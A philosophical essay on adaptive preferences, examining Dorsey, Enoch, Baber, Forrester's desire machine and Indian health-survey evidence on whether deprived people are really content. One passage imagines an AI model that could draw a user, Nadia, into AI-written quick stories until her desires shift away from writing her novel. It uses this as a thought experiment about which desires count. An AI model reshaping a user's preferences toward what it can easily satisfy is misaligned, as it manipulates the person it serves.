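Esther wants to be an obedient wife because people in her town raised her to want it. A critic might say that wants with this kind of origin count for less, and so discount her satisfactions without judging the worth of obedience. But every want has some origin, and most origins look arbitrary. A woman may love jazz only because her father owned the records, and nobody thinks it does her less good for that reason. Anyone who discounts Esther's wants has to explain why a shortage of options is a worse origin for a want than chance exposure to something.

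Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that no such explanation works. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but he claims that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

### Dorsey's two tests

An explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences must identify a fault that adaptation helps explain. If a preference would be just as faulty had it arisen in some other way, its being adaptive is not what is wrong with it.

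Nussbaum's account easily identifies a fault in Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay, because people have a right to equal treatment. But her acceptance would conflict with that right just as much if she had learned it from a book instead of adapting to her circumstances. People can also adapt without any such conflict. In Dorsey's example, a trumpet player turns to the trombone. If he comes to prefer it because the trumpet is unavailable to him, he has adapted as fully as the fox, yet no sensible list of goods ranks trumpets above trombones. Nussbaum can accept this result, since her own opera example led her to say that what matters is which thing a person has stopped wanting.

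For the same reason, Dorsey's argument helps subjectivists less than it may seem to. Suppose Ruth has a cousin, Clara, who also wanted to go to school as a small girl. Clara's parents would gladly have sent her, but she discovered fishing, lost interest in books and never went. She now feels exactly as Ruth does about reading and leads the same sort of life. Someone who thinks both women are missing something believes that reading is good even for people who don't want it, and doesn't need Ruth's history to make the point. Dorsey's argument is a problem only for someone who thinks that Ruth alone is missing something, because that person must find a difference in benefit between two women with the same attitudes and the same lives.

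Elster and Colburn would say that Ruth's indifference is less autonomous than Clara's. Dorsey replies with the example of a diabetic who comes to identify with his condition. We can suppose that he came to prefer his life with diabetes because life without it isn't available to him. But the preference may now express who he is just as well as his other preferences do. People can also lack autonomy without having adapted. In Crisp's example, a cinema audience wants ice cream because of hidden frames in the film, though no option has been closed to them. If covert influence makes a preference defective, then both the audience's preference and the fox's are defective.

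A more promising suggestion is that adapted people are biased toward what is likely. The fox thinks less of the grapes because he probably won't get them, though his chances have no bearing on how good the grapes are. Dorsey discusses a principle he calls Independence, roughly that a person's preference between two things shouldn't depend on how likely each of them is. Adapting clearly conflicts with this principle, since to adapt is to let one's preferences follow what is available. But it is hard to show that this is a fault. A man might want, in the morning, to go to a restaurant for dinner rather than have a home-cooked meal. By the afternoon he knows he will be eating at home and starts to look forward to it, and by six o'clock he wouldn't swap. His preference has followed the likelihood, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

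A defender of Independence could answer that the principle forbids only treating likelihood as a reason, and that the man simply got into the mood for dinner at home. But on that reading, many people with adapted preferences don't violate it either. Ruth's interest in books faded without her ever reasoning that they must be worthless because she would never have any.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious. She counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and formed in bad conditions. A deprived woman's preference for pineapple over mango isn't adaptive, because it doesn't threaten her flourishing. A bullfighter risks his life, but his preference isn't adaptive either if he grew up with plenty of good alternatives.

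Dorsey's tests count against this combination. The comfortable bullfighter and one who took up bullfighting because it was his only way out of poverty might love it equally. If the danger makes bullfighting bad for the poor man, it seems to make it bad for the comfortable man too. If the comfortable man's love of bullfighting makes the danger worthwhile, it is unclear why the poor man's love should count for less. The preference is faulty because it conflicts with flourishing. A preference's history can help identify some of the preferences with that fault, but it doesn't add to the explanation of what is wrong with them.

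Khader's definition may still be the right one for her purposes. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, quotes the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo's requirement that an account of adaptive preferences should be a useful tool against oppression and should identify which preferences deserve "social suspicion". An aid worker with limited time has good reason to talk to the poor bullfighter first, since he is the one who might choose differently under better conditions. So his history is a reasonable guide to where to look for a problem, though the aid worker can't tell from it what the problem is.

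### A mistake in reasoning

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, tries to meet Dorsey's challenge by finding a mistake that occurs only when people adapt, and only in some of those cases. Eftekhari distinguishes a judgement about one feature of an option, such as how sweet the grapes are, from an overall judgement about what to choose. Unavailability can reasonably influence the overall judgement, though it needn't settle it, since some people go on pursuing a hopeless aim because giving up would betray what they most value. The mistake is to let unavailability change the judgement about the feature, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes are sour.

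The same mistake can affect how important someone thinks a feature is. In Eftekhari's example, a driver is choosing between a car with good fuel efficiency and one with a more elegant interior. She cares more about fuel efficiency because she has a long commute. Then she learns that she can't get the efficient car. She may sensibly buy the other one, but if she also decides that interiors matter more than fuel efficiency, she has made a mistake, because her commute hasn't changed.

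This explanation does better than the others on Dorsey's tests. It identifies a fault, namely letting an option's unavailability change a judgement that it has no bearing on. It also implies that the trombonist isn't at fault, provided he hasn't talked himself into believing that trumpets sound bad.

Enoch (2020) gives a similar diagnosis in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the offer may give you a good reason to get yourself to believe it, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Enoch thinks adaptation often works in the same way. His example is a teenager who most wants to be a great composer, learns that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. (She has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy even to being a great composer, and not just to other careers open to her, such as law.) Wanting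 to compose would make her unhappy, which is a reason to stop wanting it but not a reason to think composing less desirable. So her new preference is irrational in one respect. Enoch adds that adapting may still be the best thing she can do, and that this irrationality doesn't imply that she is to blame or that her preference lacks autonomy.

Both diagnoses require something that the person can get wrong. If composing is desirable apart from what the teenager wants, she has lost touch with its value. But a subjectivist thinks composing was good for her only because she wanted it, so once she stops wanting it, it has no value for her to misjudge. Enoch takes this problem as a reason to doubt that preferences determine what is desirable, but a subjectivist can take it as a reason to doubt the diagnoses. Enoch also points out that many preferences depend on others, and that the dependent ones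 can go wrong even if the basic ones can't. The driver's concern about fuel depends on her commute in this way, but Ruth, as a girl, was curious about books for their own sake. The diagnosis is therefore most convincing for preferences that a subjectivist would already correct by appeal to the person's other wants, and least convincing for basic wants, where the two sides disagree.

### Injustice in a preference's history

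Enoch's main proposal is about autonomy. He considers a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to do this, is glad that she prefers it, and feels no inner conflict about it. On some theories, a preference is autonomous if it fits a person's deeper commitments, and by that standard hers is fully autonomous. Enoch thinks her complete agreement makes the case more depressing, because it shows how deeply the oppression has affected her.

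He also denies that the content of the preference explains what is wrong. A woman might give her food to her husband out of love in a society where nobody expected it, and that could be her own choice. Someone could also use unjust means to change another person's bad preferences into good ones, and the new preferences would lack autonomy despite their content. Enoch concludes that we have to look at how the preference arose and judge that history morally. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way.

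On this view, the fox in Aesop's fable does not lose his autonomy when he stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, because nobody has wronged him. But suppose the grapes were his and within his reach, and someone stole them. If he then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be autonomous, because he would have it only as a result of being wronged.

The phrase "in the appropriate way" allows for cases like that of a kidnapper who locks someone up for years in a room with a piano. The prisoner learns to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping caused the love, but Enoch thinks the preference doesn't lack autonomy, because the injustice of the kidnapping has too little to do with the piano. He admits that he can't state the rule behind this verdict. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was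 graver or played a larger part. He allows that a person can later make a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

By Dorsey's standards, Enoch attributes the fault in some adaptive preferences to something other than adaptation. A tyrant who lied to a woman until she loved his parades would wrong her and shape her preferences without closing off any of her options. Enoch could agree, since he was asking which preferences lack autonomy, not whether adaptation itself is a fault.

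Enoch doubts that satisfying such a preference does the person less good, at least if benefit consists in satisfied preferences. He compares a simple preference to an itch, which gives you the same reason to scratch wherever it came from. A theorist could say instead that preferences are responses to reasons, and then their history might matter. But this brings objective values into the theory, and Enoch doesn't see what advantage it would have over an openly objective one. He does think that an autonomous life is better for the person who lives it, other things being equal, and that choices rooted in injustice don't contribute to that good. So if Esther's upbringing wronged her, her years of obedience may lack something valuable even though she enjoyed them. This gives Enoch a reason to rank her other life higher, but it won't persuade a subjectivist, because it makes autonomy good for Esther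 whether or not she cares about it.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, raises two objections, one of which is a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He sees that he can't end the attacks and intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them so much that he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's activism nonautonomous. Enoch might reply that the man has made the preference his own, since he knows very well how he came to it. But Esther endorses her obedience too, so Enoch has to explain when an endorsement counts. He suggests that the endorsement must itself be free of the influence of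 injustice. That may exclude Esther's, but it isn't obvious that the activist's would pass either, since he has lived his whole life in a homophobic society.

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. Suppose a society offers women roles caring for others and men roles pursuing their own interests, and both sexes come to want what they are offered. None of these wants is extreme, and the society satisfies them all. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that nothing then settles either question.

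Enoch can avoid the circle when we can identify the injustice without looking at the preference it produced. Ruth's family kept her from school when she wanted to go, and that was wrong whatever she came to want later. Miriam never wanted to go, so anyone who says her upbringing wronged her must hold that girls have a right to schooling whether they want it or not. Enoch accepts that a full version of his account needs a theory of justice, so he still needs some view of what people are entitled to, even though he has avoided relying on a list of what is good for them.

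### Who may appeal to the preference

Elster's remark that the fox's indifference can't justify excluding him suggests a narrower principle. Someone who has wrongfully caused another person's preference may not cite that preference to excuse the wrong or to keep withholding what he owes. Ruth's father can't defend keeping her at home by pointing out that she has no interest in books.

Dorsey's argument is compatible with this, because the principle isn't about adaptation. It would apply equally if Ruth's father had put her off school by lying to her about it, or if a company had wrongfully changed what its users want. If a flood had destroyed the only school and left Ruth just as indifferent, the principle would not stop anybody from mentioning her indifference.

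Someone who wrongly caused a preference may not cite it to excuse the wrong or to withhold what they owe, but they may cite it for other purposes. For example, Amy's parents were wrong to force tennis on her, but she now loves the game. They may cite her love of it as a reason to buy her a racket, but not to show that they were right to force her.

The principle is about entitlement rather than benefit. What is good for Ruth can't depend on who is talking about it. If her indifference shows that the evening class would do nothing for her, it shows this whether her father or a newly arrived doctor points it out. But the principle bars only her father from citing her indifference as a defence. Similarly, a rule that stops a murderer from inheriting doesn't imply that the inheritance has lost its value.

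The council is a harder case. If it had no part in keeping Ruth at home, the narrow principle doesn't stop it from citing her indifference as a reason to cancel the class. Enoch's account of consent applies more widely. Suppose somebody lies to the young composer about her talent, and she turns to philosophy and lets you take her musical instruments. Enoch thinks her consent may not have its full force, even if someone else told the lie. Similarly, the council could not assume that Ruth's lack of interest fully waives anything it owes her, even if it had done nothing wrong. Enoch doesn't conclude that anyone may force Ruth to attend. Flawed consent isn't a reason to interfere, outsiders can rarely be sure how a preference arose, and overriding her would still deny her the final say over her own life.

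Begon argues that a preference can be a reliable guide to what benefits a person and a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A disabled student might decide against university because the universities near her are inaccessible and unwelcoming. Her decision may be sensible and good for her as things stand, but it doesn't show that she has no claim to an accessible university. Another student may have absorbed the idea that university is "not for people like them" so thoroughly that it fits everything else she believes. Begon is willing to treat even this student's preference as a good guide to her current interests, but denies that it shows what she is owed. Building ramps might be enough for the first student, who would like to go, but the second may also need discussion and encouragement.

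Conversely, Begon suggests that some deaf people may have come to prefer a life without music because of influences they wouldn't endorse if they knew of them. Their preference might then be a poor guide to what is good for them. But if they have other ways to enjoy art, Begon sees no injustice for the state to correct.

A subjectivist about benefit can accept all of this, but if he says that Esther's town wronged her while leaving her better off, he has to explain what it did wrong. In Ruth's case he can point to the wish that her family frustrated. If Esther never had such a wish, he has to defend a right to schooling that holds even for a girl who will be happier without it. He might base that right on equal treatment with her brothers, or on the fact that nobody can tell when a girl is six whether she will grow up to be like Esther or Ruth.

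## Are deprived people really content?

Esther is fictional, and the argument from adaptive preferences would matter much less if no real person resembled her. Baber thinks few do. On her reading, the women in Nussbaum's interviews chose the least bad of their options and would have taken better ones, so they never came to prefer their deprivation.

### Choosing the least bad option

Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. She uses "desire" for a felt craving, which hurts when it goes unsatisfied, and "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. Baber is on a diet and has stopped craving cheese, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers it to tofu. A low-calorie Stilton would leave her better off than losing the craving did. Jayamma likewise doesn't yearn for a better job, since yearning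 would only upset her, but Baber expects she would eagerly accept one.

We can't check this by watching Jayamma go to work. Suppose there are three options, a better job, the kiln and no wages, and only the last two are open to her. Her going to the kiln shows that she ranks it above no wages, but that is true of three of the six possible rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Her choice now | Her choice if someone offers the better job |
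|---|---|---|
| better job, kiln, no wages | kiln | better job |
| kiln, better job, no wages | kiln | kiln |
| kiln, no wages, better job | kiln | kiln |

Baber thinks the top row describes Jayamma. A woman whose preferences had adapted in the way the argument requires would belong in one of the other rows. The rows differ only in what the woman would do if she received an offer, and neither Baber nor Nussbaum describes an offer to Jayamma. Baber criticizes Nussbaum for speculating that Jayamma seemed to have no sense of being wronged. Baber's own claim that Jayamma would take the better job is also a guess, though a more plausible one.

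Vasanti ranked a home without beatings above a home with beatings, and both above destitution, but she believed that the first was out of the question. When her own family, contrary to custom, offered to take her back, she left her husband. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors. One hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences had really changed, because they weren't eager to escape when they had the chance. She thinks such changes are as rare among poor women as among hostages.

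But taking a new option doesn't prove that someone preferred it all along. In Baber's version of the fable, the fox jumps for the grapes as soon as he can reach them, which she takes to show that his preference never changed. Elster would say that the fox stopped wanting them and then started again, since he thought adapted preferences tend to reverse when the options do. Both descriptions fit the fox's behavior, but on a subjectivist view they differ over whether being without the grapes was bad for him in the meantime. Baber can say that it was, because the fox was disposed to choose them throughout. But for Heathwood a disposition to choose something isn't enough, and if the grapes didn't appeal to the fox while they were out of reach, his theory can't count their absence as a loss. So Baber's reply is much more useful to subjectivists who count dispositions to choose than to those who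 start from Railton's thought that a person's good must attract her.

Baber's view may also be one that no evidence could count against. She allows that people may be slow to take up a new option because they reasonably doubt that it is real. If Ruth stays at home when the evening class opens, Baber can say that Ruth doesn't expect the class to last. That may well be true in the first month, but it would be harder to believe after five years in which half her neighbours had learned to read.

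Surveys about domestic violence seem to show widespread adaptation. In Rwanda, 96% of women told interviewers that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many women who give this answer are describing the local rules, especially if they have never encountered any others. She points out that the share of women who agreed fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over about the same period. Schooling and household wealth also predict disagreement much better than paid work does, as we would expect if women's answers depend on whether they have heard about other ways to live. These figures fit a real change in women's values equally well. But even a sincere yes is weak evidence of what a woman prefers for herself, because she can believe that a husband may beat a wife who cooks badly without wanting to be beaten.

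### Who reports being ill

Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar covers far more people than Nussbaum's interviews, and the difference he noticed has lasted. Srinivasan and colleagues analysed a national survey from 2014 and found that the odds of reporting a recent illness in Bihar were 0.315 times those in Kerala, after adjusting for factors such as schooling, household spending and age. In the 2025 survey, 39.7% of people in Kerala reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, according to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*. The national figure was 13.1%, according to Down To Earth's *State of Health*.

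As the first of those headlines suggests, Kerala's population is ageing, and older people are ill more often. Ageing can't easily account for all of the gap in 2014, though Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted only for three broad age bands. People in Kerala also go into hospital at more than three times the national rate, according to South First's *Kerala's healthcare paradox* (2026). They may be sicker, or they may have more hospitals and use them.

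If deprivation makes people overlook their illnesses, we might expect those with the least schooling to report the fewest. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested this with three national surveys from 1995 to 2004 and found the reverse. By Srinivasan and colleagues' account of the results, people with no education were two and a half times as likely as those who had studied beyond secondary school to say they had been ill in the past 15 days. The 2014 survey had a similar gradient, with odds 41% lower for the most educated than for people who couldn't read. (Household spending made little difference, and the richest fifth were about two percentage points more likely to report an illness than the poorest.)

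Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people say about their health. That is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Sen. Suppose that 60% of unschooled people are ill and half of those who are ill say so, while 20% of graduates are ill and all of them say so. The unschooled would report more illness than the graduates, 30% against 20%, even though half of their illness went unreported. Researchers would need medical examinations to find out whether this is happening.

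*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares people's reports of high blood pressure with readings taken in the same survey, which covered people aged 45 to 85 in four states in 2010. In Rajasthan, 3% of people reported the condition and 47% had it. In Kerala, both figures were 33%. The match in Kerala is partly luck, since 57% of people there with high readings hadn't reported the condition, and 28% of those with normal readings had. (Some of those with normal readings who reported it were probably taking medicine that worked.) Across the four states, people who could read were about seven percentage points less likely to have high blood pressure without reporting it.

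So Sen was right that reported illness can badly understate real illness where schooling and medical care are poor. But the interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, which often has no symptoms. A farmer in Rajasthan who says no may never have seen a doctor, and we can't tell from his answer whether he is resigned to his health or content with it.

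A larger survey, from 2017 and 2018, also asked people how they felt. Choi, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Differential health reporting error among older adults in India*, studied 64,866 people aged 45 and over and found that those with little or no schooling were more likely to have high blood pressure or signs of depression without reporting a diagnosis. Among people with no schooling, the share with signs of depression exceeded the share with a diagnosis by about 50 percentage points, compared with about 30 points among people with postgraduate education. Few people at any level had a diagnosis, so most of this difference comes from the signs of depression, which interviewers identified from people's answers to ten questions about their mood. The people with the least schooling were therefore the most likely to say they felt bad. A short questionnaire can't diagnose depression, but these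 answers don't fit well with the idea that deprived people are generally content.

### Widows and widowers

In the 1944 survey at Singur, far fewer widows than widowers complained about their health, and Sen assumed that the widows were really worse off. Nobody can now test this assumption for Singur, but recent data let us test it for India as a whole. *Widow and Widower Mortality in India* (Hossain, Reed and colleagues) followed 86,447 people who were married or widowed in 2004 and 2005, and recorded who had died seven years later.

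Among women aged 25 to 59, about 7% of the widows and 3% of the wives had died. Much of this gap arises because widows are older. After adjusting for age, region and wealth, the researchers found that the odds of dying were about 30% higher for widows than for married women, and about 60% higher for widowers than for married men. From the age of 60, they found no clear difference for either sex after adjusting for age.

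The widows' extra risk appeared only where women had less freedom, such as households where they covered their heads or faces and places where people said wife-beating was common. This supports Sen's view that widows suffer from the way others treat them. Earlier studies that Hossain and colleagues review also found that widows have worse nutrition and mental health than married women, and get less health care than widowers.

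Losing a spouse nevertheless seems to raise the risk of death more for men. Hossain and James (2023), in *Widowhood status, morbidity, and mortality in India*, found that young widowers who were already ill were especially vulnerable, and suggested that they get less care and live less healthily after their wives die. This may be partly because Indian widowers often remarry and widows rarely do, so the men who remain widowed tend to be those with the poorest prospects. Either way, a widower who complains about his health may have good reason to. If many of the men in Singur really were unwell, the figures there look less like a contrast between stoical women and pampered men. Sen's assumption holds up well when we compare widows with married women, but much less clearly when we compare widows with widowers, as he did.

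### Recovering from disability and poverty

Health surveys can show that people have illnesses they don't report. But to find out whether people become content with a bad situation, we need to ask the same people about their lives before and after it begins.

In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that interviewed the same German and British people year after year. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after, and a smaller British group for a shorter time. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated a larger recovery in *Does Happiness Adapt?*. They found that disabled people in Britain regain roughly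 30% to 50% of the life satisfaction they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. Someone who fell from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale would climb back to about 5 or 5.5.

People seem to adapt even less to poverty. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) used interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied with their lives when they fell into poverty and stayed less satisfied for as long as they remained poor.

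These results make it hard to believe that people can get used to anything. They are averages, though, so some people may recover completely even when the average barely changes. They also come from adults in rich countries who knew a better life first and could see others still living it. They are therefore better evidence about people like Ruth, who once wanted what she lacks, than about people like her neighbour Miriam, who never did.

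### Expectations, scales and desires

In her LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns describes a general worry about deprived people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. Several changes could produce such a report. Suppose Tom rates his life at 7 out of 10, loses the use of his legs and drops to 4, then gives his life a 6 some years later. He may be using the scale differently, with a 10 now meaning the best life open to someone who can't walk rather than the best life he could imagine. He may have lowered his expectations, so that he would still love to walk but no longer wakes up disappointed. Or his desires may have changed, so that he now cares about his garden and chess club and rarely thinks about walking.

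| What changed | Does Tom feel better than when he said 4? | Does he still want to walk? | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| His use of the scale | No | Yes | Only the measurement of benefit |
| His expectations | Yes | Yes | Measurement, and theories on which feeling satisfied is what benefits people |
| His desires | Yes | No | Measurement by reports or desires, and the desire-satisfaction theory |

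To detect differences in how people use a scale, researchers describe an imaginary person's health, ask everyone to rate it, and look for groups that give the same description different ratings. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* explains that such descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, help to separate real differences in health from differences in how people answer. It also mentions evidence that older women judge their own health by a more optimistic standard than older men do. If the widows at Singur did the same, some of the gap between them and the widowers came from how they used the scale, and that part doesn't count against any theory of benefit.

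Vignettes can't distinguish lowered expectations from changed desires, because Tom might rate an imaginary patient the same way in either case. But the difference matters a great deal to a desire theorist. If Tom has only lowered his expectations, he still has a strong frustrated desire, so the desire theorist can say that he is worse off for not walking, however cheerful he sounds. This is harder to say on a theory like Sumner's, which bases benefit on being satisfied with one's life, because Tom's satisfaction is real and well informed, and nobody has conditioned him.

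Desire theorists face a problem only if a deprived person has lost the desire for what they lack, and even then it matters what replaced that desire, as Lemaire's totals show. Little of the evidence from India is about lost desires. The farmer in Rajasthan simply doesn't know that he has high blood pressure, and he has undergone none of Tom's changes.

One possible Esther is enough for a counterexample to subjectivism as a theory of what benefit is, and the survey data can't rule her out. But the data do weaken Sen and Nussbaum's further claim that a government which relied on people's desires would go badly wrong in practice. That claim depends on how many people have lost the desires in question, and the data give no reason to think the number is large.

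### When disabled people say they are content

Some disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are and wouldn't take a cure. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) warns against dismissing this testimony as adaptation. She argues that people who do so must already assume that disability is bad for those who have it, which the testimony gives us reason to doubt. How the preference arose isn't enough on its own to justify the dismissal. A gay man in a hostile society may also have fewer options than his neighbours and be glad to be gay, and few people would now tell him that he has merely adapted. Khader makes a related argument in her chapter *Adaptive Preferences*, that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy encourages others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

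Begon replies that this kind of criticism conflates two uses of the term "adaptive preference". We can deny that people's preferences settle what they are owed, as she does with her university students, without doubting that they know what is good for them. I think this answers the charge of disrespect where justice is concerned. But it doesn't help critics of subjectivism, because they claim that contented people can be wrong about their own good.

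Their best answer to Barnes is to appeal to people who have lived both with and without a disability. People who became disabled as adults can compare the two, and on average their satisfaction fell and never fully recovered. This is real evidence, and it doesn't assume that disability is bad. But the fall may come partly from losing a job or from how other people behave, and someone deaf since birth never went through such a change. An average fall also wouldn't justify overruling the people who have lived both ways and say they would not go back.

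Baber's test adds to the difficulty for critics of subjectivism, who need an example of somebody who would refuse the better option and is plainly worse off without it. The women of Andhra Pradesh welcomed clean water as soon as they thought they could get it, which leaves little doubt that they had been missing something but also suggests that they had never stopped preferring it. Disabled people who would turn down a cure clearly don't want one, but it is much less clear that they are missing anything. The firmer and better informed a person's refusal is, the more anyone who isn't already an objective theorist will see it as evidence that the option wouldn't be better for her.

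## Should a change of desires be judged by the desires before it or after it?

Complete adaptation may be rare, but a theory of benefit still has to determine whether it leaves a person better or worse off. In *The Desire Machine* (2024), the philosopher Paul Forrester imagines neuroscientists who can operate on people so that they want everything that actually happens. The patients are delighted with the world and have no frustrated desires. Because they never want anything to be different, they also stop trying to change anything and become lethargic.

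The desire machine case is modelled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experience they like while nothing outside it changes. Most people think plugging into it would not be good for them, which is a problem for hedonism, the view that only pleasure benefits us. Desire theorists can explain this judgment, since people in the experience machine don't really get what they want. But people who have been through the desire machine do get what they want, so if satisfied desires make a person well off, it seems everyone should have the operation.

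### A novel or quick stories

A less drastic case raises the same problem. Nadia wants to write a novel, and she has ten months and an AI assistant. The assistant can leave her alone, help her with the novel, or draw her into making quick stories that the assistant mostly writes. After a month of quick stories, she would want more of them and would find the novel a nuisance from then on.

Suppose that by her present desires a month of help is worth 4 and a month of quick stories −2. By the desires she would acquire, a month of help is worth −1 and a month of quick stories 8. Being left alone is worth 0 either way. If the assistant keeps to one course for all ten months, the totals are:

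| What the assistant does | Value by the desires she has now | Value by the desires she would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Helps with the novel | 40 | −10 |
| Shifts her to quick stories | −20 | 80 |

We normally judge a decision by what the person wants when she makes it, which here favours the novel. But Forrester points out that this standard counts against almost every change of desire. Someone who stops wanting a thing usually stops trying to get it, so by her present desires it is bad to lose any of them. It would follow that we should never have given up what we wanted as children. (There are exceptions, such as people who wish they enjoyed exercise.)

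Judging by later desires avoids this result but leads to a worse one. Suppose a man could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby. Each change would be supported by the desire it produced, so the only reason left to prefer one is that woodworking is easier to get. But if easily satisfied desires are better to have, then desires that are already satisfied are best, and those are the only kind the desire machine supplies. Adding up satisfactions, as Lemaire and Barrett do, doesn't help, because the machine produces an enormous total.

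Rosa Terlazzo accepts judgements from both standpoints, arguing that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. An experience may change someone so much that what she now prefers is better for her than the alternatives, even though, before the change, it may have been better for her to change in some other way. An education might now only disrupt the life Esther loves, although at six she might have done better to grow up into a woman who wanted an education. Terlazzo's view explains how we can regret Esther's upbringing without wanting to undo its results. It is less useful to Nadia's assistant, because the assistant has to act before the change and most of its effects come afterwards.

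### Coherence and fittingness

Some desire theorists try to allow ordinary changes of desire, but rule out the machine that would make a person desire everything that happens, by asking how well new desires cohere with old ones. A person's desires can conflict, as when she wants something and also wants not to want it. On this approach, a change is rational if it removes such conflicts. Nobody's present desires would develop in this way into a desire for everything that happens, so nobody should use the machine.

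Forrester has three objections. When we make our beliefs more coherent, observation keeps them in touch with the world, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. Dorsey's value data won't, because anyone who had been through the machine would report that life was excellent. Coherence also seems the wrong standard. A person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Forrester's own desires are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five. Finally, even if coherence shows that we shouldn't enter the machine, it doesn't show that we would be worse off afterwards.

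The point about childhood is the least convincing, since a child's desires change over many years and each step may make sense at the time. But this doesn't help much against the machine, which could also work slowly, changing one desire a week. The last objection matters more because the argument from adaptive preferences is about benefit, not rationality.

Forrester's own solution is that the more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction benefits the person. Fears and beliefs can also be fitting. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog could harm you, and a belief is fitting if it is true. He thinks a desire presents its object as good, so it is fitting if the object really is desirable. People who have been through the machine want every injustice that occurs, but injustice is not desirable, so getting what they want does them little good.

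Whether this is enough depends on the number and weight of the desires, because Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still do some good. Twenty satisfied desires with an average weight of 0.9 add up to 18. If the machine gives the same person a thousand satisfied desires with an average weight of 0.05, they add up to 50, so on his view she should still have the operation. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to give worthless desires no weight, and perhaps also limit how much she gains from wanting good things that have nothing to do with her, such as a stranger's recovery.

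He acknowledges that fittingness means giving up pure subjectivism, but he calls the departure partial because what is desirable can differ from one individual to another. For example, it is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. The theory still implies that satisfying a desire is what benefits a person, but how much it benefits her no longer depends on her attitudes alone. This makes the theory more useful for Esther's case than for Ruth's. The satisfaction Esther gets from obedience can count for less, but reading still wouldn't benefit Ruth if she never came to want it. Nadia's assistant would have to judge whether writing a novel is about twice as worth wanting as making quick stories, since the assistant can satisfy her later desires twice as well as her present ones.

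### Improvements that never run in a circle

Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that preferences don't change. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, drops this assumption but still wants to measure progress by people's own preferences. He calls preferences "adaptive" when they favour what a person already has. If someone who is used to x prefers y, she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there. Fixed preferences count as a special case.

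People with adaptive preferences may prefer A when they are used to A, and B when they are used to B, as Nadia does. Von Weizsäcker asks whether they could get from A to B by smaller steps, each of which they prefer when they take it, and whether similar steps could take them back. If both were possible, people could end up where they started even though every step counted as an improvement, and the word "improvement" would mean very little.

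He proves that under certain conditions this can't happen. The proof is simple if we can score satisfaction and assume that people never enjoy a thing more than when they are used to it. Suppose Karl is used to tea, which he scores at 5, and he scores coffee at 6. He switches to coffee, gets used to it and now scores it at 8. Then he tries cocoa, which he scores at 9 at first and at 10 once he is used to it. He will never see a return to tea as an improvement, because tea can't score more than 5 whatever he is used to.

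If we have only rankings, adaptive preferences are not enough, as von Weizsäcker shows with an example of three baskets of goods:

| Basket the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive in his sense, yet the person will happily go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. To rule this out, he assumes that preferences vary continuously and that people always prefer a basket with more of every good they already consume. He also assumes that if we draw lines joining baskets that a person values equally, the lines for two different tastes cross no more than once. (With more than two goods he needs a further condition.)

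He also proves a partial converse. Suppose that no series of improvements leads back to where it started, and that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on the tastes they started with. Then there is a fixed scale that ranks all the baskets, and one basket ranks above another exactly when some series of improvements leads from the lower one to the higher one.

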